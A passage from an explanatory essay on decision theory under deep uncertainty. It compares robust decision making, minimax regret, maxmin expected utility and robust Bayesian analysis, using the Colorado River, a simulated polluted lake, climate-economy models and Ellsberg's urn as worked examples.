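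A more serious objection is that every future runs through the same simulation. The 1,200 futures differed in river flow and starting storage. If the model is wrong about how a dam performs at low water, or how much water people will use, the error can appear in all 1,200. The Basin Study at least varied demand. Defenders of the method reply that analysts can vary doubtful parts of a model too, and the bureau did test different assumptions about deliveries to Mexico. They add that a model can be useful for finding weaknesses in a plan even if nobody would trust its forecasts. However, it can reveal only the weaknesses it is able to represent, no matter how many times it is run.

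The choice of standard can also decide which plan looks best. A plan passed the bureau's test for Lake Powell only if the lake never fell below 3,500 feet in the 408 months from 2027 to 2060. Suppose plan A falls below that level for a single month in 60 per cent of futures, while plan B stays below it for ten years in 40 per cent. Plan B looks more robust, because it passes in 60 per cent of futures and plan A in only 40. Counting months reverses the ranking, since the lake is too low about 0.15 per cent of the time under plan A and about 12 per cent under plan B. The bureau's final analysis did report the percentage of months above 3,500 feet. Minimax regret would not need a fixed standard, but people would still have to decide how to compare a foot of water in Lake Powell with a cut to Arizona's supply.

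Some experts and water managers thought the draft's cuts were too small in some scenarios and its flow estimates too optimistic, according to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough*. The draft's futures included flows much lower than any measured. But nearly three quarters of the futures were wetter on average than the years since 2000, so a plan could pass in most of them and still fail if the present drought continued. The bureau had also removed 996 very wet sequences before choosing the last 150, because it doubted such high flows. The final analysis dealt with much of this problem by reporting results separately for four ranges of flow, from 12–13 maf down to less than 10 maf, so that success in wet futures no longer hid failure in dry ones.

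There is little evidence that the method improves outcomes. The bureau first used it in 2012, and by August 2026 both reservoirs had reached record lows. These lows are only weak evidence against the method, because the 2007 guidelines were still in force and the drought was exceptionally severe. The number of people who used the website shows interest in the method, but they might have reached equally good plans without it.

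Analysts could compare robust decision making with the older risk percentages by borrowing a test from research on investing. They would use only the flow records and projections available in 2007, choose one set of rules with each method, and simulate how each set would have performed since. The test would cover only one drought on one river, and the analysts would have to avoid choosing futures and standards with the outcome in mind.

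## A simulated lake and the dispute over hidden probabilities

Researchers can rerun a simulation under different decision rules, which they can't do with the last twenty years on the Colorado River. They also choose the simulation's true state of the world, so they can see what happens when a decision rests on a mistaken estimate. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compares several rules for choosing how much to pollute a simulated lake that turns cloudy above some unknown level of pollution. The robust methods did well. Philosophers have since questioned their supporters' belief that these methods avoid using probabilities.

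### The lake

A village on the shore of a clear lake wants to develop, and development adds phosphorus to the water. Above a critical concentration, the threshold, the lake begins to recycle its own phosphorus and turns murky. Let *X*ₜ be the concentration in year *t*, *L*ₜ the village's pollution that year and *b*ₜ the natural inflow, which averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.04. While the lake is clear,

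*X*ₜ₊₁ = 0.2*X*ₜ + *b*ₜ + *L*ₜ.

Once *X*ₜ reaches the threshold, recycling adds another 0.25 every year.

If the village holds its pollution at a constant *L*, a clear lake settles at an average level of (0.1 + *L*)/0.8 and a cloudy one at (0.35 + *L*)/0.8. With no pollution, those levels are 0.125 and about 0.44. So if the threshold is below 0.44, a lake that has turned cloudy will normally stay cloudy even if the village stops polluting. If the threshold is higher, the village can get its clear water back.

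Each unit of pollution adds 1 to the village's score, because it comes with development. Each cloudy year subtracts 10, and cutting pollution back subtracts a smaller amount. A strategy consists of three numbers: the pollution allowed at the start, the most it can rise in a year, and a safety margin below the estimated threshold. The villagers revise their estimate every year, but their observations become accurate only when the phosphorus is close to the threshold and the lake is close to ruin.

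ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise based on the paper, supposes that evidence from nearby lakes has led the villagers to believe their threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.9, most likely around 0.8. If they trust this estimate completely, the strategy with the highest expected utility starts with pollution of 0.31 and lets it rise by up to 0.027 a year. That works well if the threshold is 0.9, but if it is 0.3, the average concentration is already above it after one year, at 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.31 = 0.435, and the damage is permanent.

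### When robustness paid

Lempert and Collins compared expected utility with the precautionary principle and with three versions of robustness. One version gives up some performance under the best estimate to depend less on that estimate. Another requires a strategy that performs acceptably across a wide range of thresholds, and the third keeps options open. All three versions led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different options.

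The exercise shows why both conditions matter. It compares the confident strategy with a gradual one, which starts at 0.01 and rises by up to 0.01 a year. The figures are rough because the instructor could not reproduce the paper exactly and guessed the gradual strategy from a graph. The last row adds a complete ban on pollution, which earns nothing and has almost no chance of making the lake cloudy.

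| Strategy | Value if the threshold is 0.3 | Value if the threshold is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | −310.8 | 15.2 |
| Gradual | −17.4 | 7.3 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

To trade performance against dependence on the estimate, Lempert and Collins scored each strategy by

*V* = *zR*(best) + (1 − *z*)*R*(worst),

where *z* is the villagers' confidence in their best estimate, *R*(best) is the strategy's expected regret if that estimate is right, and *R*(worst) is its expected regret under the least favourable alternative. A lower *V* is better. With the figures in the table, the villagers should choose the confident strategy over the gradual one only if they are at least 97 per cent sure of their estimate.

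The uncertainty is therefore "deep enough" here once the villagers see more than about a 3 per cent chance of the low threshold. They also need a good set of options, because with only the confident strategy and the ban, they would have to either risk the lake or give up development. The gradual strategy has the highest expected value of the three whenever the chance of the low threshold is between about 2.6 and 29 per cent.

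But those are expected values, and a Bayesian could have calculated them. The confident strategy fails because it relies on a distribution, based on evidence from some other lakes, that gives a threshold below 0.4 less than a 1 per cent chance. A Bayesian who thought there was a 1 in 20 chance that the other lakes were misleading and the threshold was 0.3 would also have chosen the gradual strategy. The Shuttle's managers had the same problem with a vastly overconfident prior. The lake is good evidence against trusting a single best estimate, but weaker evidence against expected utility.

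The mistake can still be hard to avoid in practice. *The Lake Problem*, a guide to research on such models, describes a study by Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2003), who found that people who maximise expected utility while unsure of the threshold can make a lake collapse repeatedly.

### A hundred models of the climate and the economy

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues published a more realistic comparison in July 2026, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built 100 models by combining five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two sets of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming. They calculated the best emissions path for each model, then tested all 100 paths in all 100 models and recorded the regret in each case.

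The path with the smallest maximum regret cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. It holds peak warming to between 1.8 and 2.6°C, depending on the model, whereas some of the 10,000 combinations reach 5°C. Rennels and colleagues also gave every model an equal probability and calculated the path with the highest expected welfare, which reaches net zero nearly thirty years later.

Minimax regret favours speed here because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and in the worst cases fifteen times as much. The largest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Economists disagree about whether it does, and minimax regret gives the possibility great influence without anyone having to say how likely it is.

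Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the smallest average regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. They take the agreement as a sign that the result doesn't depend much on how they measure regret. However, minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing expected welfare with equal probabilities for all the models. A path's average regret is the average welfare of the best path in each model minus the path's own average welfare, and the first of these averages is the same for every path.

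So two calculations that should agree gave dates nearly thirty years apart, probably because they used different sets of paths. The regret rules were limited to 100 paths, each the best for one model, while the equal-probability calculation could use any path. An example with two models shows how much that can matter.

| Policy | Mild damage | Severe damage | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
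| Slow cuts | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Fast cuts | 40 | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Medium cuts | 75 | 85 | 80 | 25 |

If analysts consider only policies that are best for one of the models, fast cuts win under either rule, but medium cuts, which are best for neither model, beat fast cuts under both rules. The robust path may likewise be fast partly because compromises were left off the list. The study would be more convincing if it had also let minimax regret choose from every possible path. Unlike the plan for the Thames, the candidate policies also never change as people learn, and a policy that can speed up later has less need to start fast.

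### The argument for doing without probabilities

Supporters of robust methods accept that people should maximise expected utility when they know the risks well. Their case for doing something else under deep uncertainty runs roughly as follows:

1. Under deep uncertainty, the evidence doesn't justify any precise probability.
2. Maximising expected utility requires precise probabilities.
3. Robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that is good enough in the widest range of futures, doesn't require them.
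4. People shouldn't base large decisions on numbers that their evidence doesn't justify.
5. So under deep uncertainty they should use robust satisficing instead of maximising expected utility.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion needs further support, because maximin and minimax regret don't require probabilities either. Past results can't yet provide it because, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, policies chosen with these methods are meant to work over many decades, so nobody has seen how they turn out. Studies of the methods have looked at how decision-makers use and perceive them. The argument therefore depends mainly on its premises.

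### Does a consistent person need a probability?

The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence about climate change doesn't fix the probabilities. He recommends making a best guess at them anyway and maximising expected value, because expected value theory is so well founded. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the best policy according to one guess may be disastrous according to others that the evidence also allows. The confident strategy for the lake is an example.

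Broome's confidence in the theory rests partly on coherence arguments, which are meant to show that a person whose choices are consistent must act as if they had probabilities. The simplest of these arguments use bets. Suppose the reservoir town's engineer pays $60 for a ticket worth $100 if the future is dry, and another $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it is wet. The engineer has spent $120 and will collect $100 whatever happens. The prices of the two tickets must add up to $100 to avoid this, just as the probabilities of the two futures must add up to 1.

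This gives a single probability only to someone who would buy and sell a ticket at the same price. The engineer in the earlier example would pay at most $25 for a dry ticket and would sell one for no less than $60. For a wet ticket, the prices are $40 and $75. Nobody can combine trades at those prices to guarantee that the engineer loses. Savage's theorem rules out a gap between buying and selling prices by assuming that a person can rank any two acts. People who doubt that deep uncertainty allows precise probabilities can reasonably doubt this assumption too, since it requires the engineer to rank a dry ticket against every price from $25 to $60.

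In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that violate another of Savage's axioms. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays the amount shown.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33 |
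| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | $67 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. No probabilities fit both choices, because preferring A to B implies that red is more likely than black, while preferring D to C implies that black is more likely than red. The two pairs differ only in what a yellow ball pays, and within each pair it pays the same on both bets. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a result that two options share should not affect the choice between them.

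Ellsberg reported that some people who preferred bets with known odds wanted to keep their choices even after thinking about the conflict with Savage's theory. Defenders of Savage can call these choices mistakes, like errors in arithmetic, but people usually want to correct their arithmetic when someone points out an error. Economists still disagree about whether the common preference for known odds shows anything about how people ought to choose.

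Maxmin expected utility turns the preference into a rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler, who later developed case-based decision theory, proposed it in 1989. Instead of one probability distribution, the person holds a set *P* of distributions that their evidence allows. They value each act *a* by its lowest expected utility anywhere in the set,

*V*(*a*) = min over *p* in *P* of Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*),

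where *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s* and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the act in that state. They then choose the act with the highest *V*. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to two thirds, which gives the last column of the table. The rule picks A over B and D over C, as many people do.

This rule is less pessimistic than maximin because the set can leave out extreme probabilities. If the engineer puts the chance of a dry future between 0.25 and 0.60, the lowest expected values are 60 for the large reservoir, 46 for the small one and 63 for the extendable one. The town therefore builds the extendable reservoir, whereas under maximin it would build the large one.

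### What a range of probabilities can cost

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people should have precise probabilities. His argument uses two bets offered one right after the other. Suppose the council treats its two members' estimates for a dry future, 0.1 and 0.8, as the ends of a range. The first bet loses $10 if the future is dry and wins $15 if it is wet. The second wins $15 if it is dry and loses $10 if it is wet. A council that takes both is certain to gain $5.

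If *p* is the chance of a dry future, the first bet is worth 15 − 25*p* on average, which could be as low as −$5. The second is worth 25*p* − 10, which could be as low as −$7.50. A council that applied maxmin expected utility to each bet separately would refuse both, and miss the $5 it was guaranteed to gain by taking both. A council with a precise value for *p* would accept at least one, because the first bet is worth taking whenever *p* is below 0.6 and the second whenever it is above 0.4.

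A council that knows both bets are coming can avoid this problem by looking ahead. It can compare taking both, which is worth $5 for certain, with refusing both, which is worth nothing. Once it has accepted the first bet, the second removes all the risk, so it has no reason to back out. This comparison follows Savage in treating a whole plan as a single act, which people can do even if they reject his precise probabilities.

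The loss is more likely when nobody expects the second offer. A council might turn down a drought scheme one year because the future could be wet, then turn down a flood scheme two years later because it could be dry, although the two together would have been a bargain. A council that holds a range of probabilities can therefore lose out, but it can avoid much of the loss by considering related decisions together. Whether the remaining loss is worse than acting on a made-up probability depends on how wrong that probability might be. The council misses out on $5 in the bets, while a mistaken best guess loses the village about 300 at the lake.

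### Counting futures

The claim that robust satisficing needs no probabilities is more doubtful. Suppose one flood plan works if the water rises less than 7 units, and a more expensive plan is worth its cost only if the rise is between 4 and 12 units. Analysts spread possible futures evenly over a range, test both plans in each, and count the futures in which each plan succeeds.

| Plan | Passes if the rise is from 0 to 10 | Passes if the rise is from 0 to 20 |
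|---|---|---|
| Works below 7 | 70% | 35% |
| Works between 4 and 12 | 60% | 40% |

The cheaper plan is more robust over the shorter range and less robust over the longer one. The ranking reverses because of how many large rises in water level the analysts chose to include, although the plans and the evidence about the water are the same in both cases.

This is the first of two challenges that Mogensen and Thorstad raise. To say that one plan succeeds in more futures than another, analysts need some measure of how much each group of futures counts, and that measure behaves like a probability. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this in an early paper on robustness (1972), which Mogensen and Thorstad cite. If an acceptable outcome scores 1, an unacceptable one scores 0, and every future is equally likely, a plan's expected utility is exactly the share of futures in which it succeeds. On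 this view, an analyst who counts futures is still using expected utility, with equal probabilities and a very crude scale of values.

Supporters can reply that they don't use the counts to choose a plan. Lempert and colleagues have written that their method reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider, and doesn't determine the best strategy. Changing the sample doesn't change where a plan fails, as the Colorado example showed. Some comparisons also need no weights. A plan that works for any rise below 9 passes in every future where the first plan passes, and in some others, so it is at least as robust however anyone counts the futures. But people often have to choose between plans that fail in different futures, and then they need some idea of which futures matter more.

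Another reply is to count the probability distributions that the evidence allows, instead of futures, and see under how many of them a plan has an acceptable expected value. Savage had already objected that anyone who can say how likely each distribution is to be correct can average them into one precise probability, as Friedman and Zeckhauser did with the estimates of Obama's advisers.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest how a defender of robust methods could answer. Savage's averaging makes sense if one of the probabilities is correct and the person doesn't know which. But the philosopher James Joyce argues that no single number is correct when the evidence is incomplete. On his view, the right response to vague evidence is a vague opinion, which the whole set represents. A measure of how much of the set supports a plan is then not a probability, just as the share of a committee that supports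 a plan is not the chance that the plan will work.

That answer may work for sets of probabilities, but analysts usually count futures, and exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to answer in that case. They also note that supporters of robust methods often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct probability exists.

So robust satisficing does seem to need probabilities when plans are scored in the usual way. The method is still useful, but analysts should choose their sample of futures as carefully as a Bayesian chooses a prior, and show how the ranking of plans changes with the sample. The final analysis for the Colorado River did this by reporting dry futures separately.

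### Good enough or best

Mogensen and Thorstad also argue that supporters of robust methods need a reason to satisfice, that is, to count the futures, or the probability distributions, in which an option is good enough. A person who wants a robust option could instead count those in which each option is the best. Martin Starr proposed a rule of this kind in 1966, and those supporters name it as an inspiration.

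The economist Herbert Simon's defence of satisficing only weakly supports its use in robust analysis. Simon described someone who looks at options one at a time and stops at the first that meets their standard, because searching takes effort. In a robust analysis, the computer has already tested all the options, so picking the best takes no more searching.

Mogensen and Thorstad find a better defence in the theory of voting. They treat each probability distribution in the set as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter casts one vote for the option with the highest expected value. Suppose 60 per cent favour combining a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40 per cent favour a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If analysts then list two versions of the combined policy, one with a larger subsidy, its supporters may split evenly between them. The tax alone then wins with 40 per cent against 30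 and 30, although no voter has changed their mind about it.

Satisficing works like approval voting, in which each voter supports every option that meets the standard. Most voters who approve of one version of the combined policy will approve of the other, so splitting the policy does no harm. This matters a lot in policy analysis because analysts can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

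The defence works only if the standard is fixed, such as a minimum income per person. Analysts who use robust methods often set a limit on regret instead, and a strategy's regret depends on which other strategies it is compared with. The lake exercise follows Lempert and Collins in treating a regret of up to 12 as acceptable. If the comparison includes only the confident and gradual strategies, the gradual one passes at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.9. Adding the ban, which is worth 0 if the threshold is 0.3, raises the gradual strategy's regret at that threshold to 17.4, so it fails even though neither the lake nor the strategy has changed.

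Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers don't want to look foolish later when their choice is compared with the alternatives they rejected. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more to keep irrelevant options from affecting the decision. They add that a catastrophe is bad by a fixed standard. If the Earth became uninhabitable, that would be a catastrophe even if people discovered at the same moment that no policy could have prevented it, which would make the regret zero.

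They don't claim to have settled the matter. Approval voting may be better than giving each voter a single vote, but there are many other voting systems, and some of them need no standard. A standard also doesn't measure how badly an option fails, which was the problem with the pass-or-fail test for Lake Powell.

### Futures that nobody has listed

Supporters of robust methods can also argue that the list of futures is never complete. An option that does tolerably in every future people have thought of might be more likely to survive one they haven't. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this defence but aren't sure whether to accept it. The defence is plausible when an option's strength is general, as with Artemis II's free-return path, but less so when analysts have adjusted a plan to do tolerably in the particular futures in their model.

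*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) sets out a condition for when unlisted futures should count in favour of a safe option. It builds on work by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who considered a choice between a safe option and one that does better in the listed futures but is "subject to unfavorable surprises". The decision-maker gives some weight to all the futures they haven't listed, and sets limits on how much better the safe option would be in those unlisted futures.

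Suppose an unlisted future has a weight of 0.05, and the safe option would be better in it by between 20 and 200. In the listed futures, the riskier option is better by 3 after weighting. Someone who maximises expected welfare can be sure the safe option is better only if its smallest weighted advantage exceeds 3, but that advantage is 0.05 × 20, or 1. Minimax regret uses the largest advantage, which gives the riskier option a weighted regret of 0.05 × 200, or 10. If the safe option's largest weighted regret in the listed futures is 6, someone using minimax regret chooses the safe option.

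The condition explains how a reasonable person could favour caution without being able to describe the danger. But they still have to choose the 0.05, and they could not determine from any data whether it should be 0.01 instead. With 0.01, the largest weighted regret from a surprise falls to 2, and minimax regret favours the riskier option.

### Expected utility with a range

The remaining premise, that maximising expected utility requires a precise probability, often fails in practice because a range is enough, as it was for the reservoir town's engineer. Robust Bayesian analysis keeps Bayes' rule and expected utility but applies them to every probability distribution that the evidence allows. If one option has the highest expected utility under all of them, it is the clear choice. If none does, the analyst can still discard any option that does worse than some other option under all of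 them.

*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) recommends this as a way to relax standard Bayesian theory without abandoning its rigour. It applies the method to an invasive species, using an expert's judgements of matters such as the cost and feasibility of each response. People may be as unsure how much cost matters compared with harm to wildlife as they are about the chance of eradicating the species, so the method can allow for ranges in both. The calculation is simple when the values are added together, because the highest and lowest results then lie at the edges of the ranges and the analyst only has to check those.

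Suppose the villagers can say only that the chance of the lake's threshold being 0.3, rather than 0.9, is between 5 and 20 per cent. Across that range, the gradual strategy's expected utility goes from 6.0 to 2.3, the confident strategy's is negative, and the ban's is zero. The gradual strategy is the best of the three throughout, so the villagers can choose it without agreeing on a single probability. They can use expected utility this way without claiming to know more than they do or deciding how many futures of each kind to count.

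If the range is 1 to 40 per cent, each of the three strategies is best somewhere in it, so the analysis doesn't settle which to choose. The ban is best under maxmin expected utility, because the gradual strategy could be worth as little as −2.6. Mogensen and Thorstad object to this rule because a single extreme probability can outweigh all the moderate ones. The gradual strategy is best under minimax regret over the same range, since its largest expected regret is about 5, compared with 12 for the ban. The villagers could also try to narrow the range before they choose. If they brought the top of it down from 40 to 25 per cent, the gradual strategy would be best under both rules.
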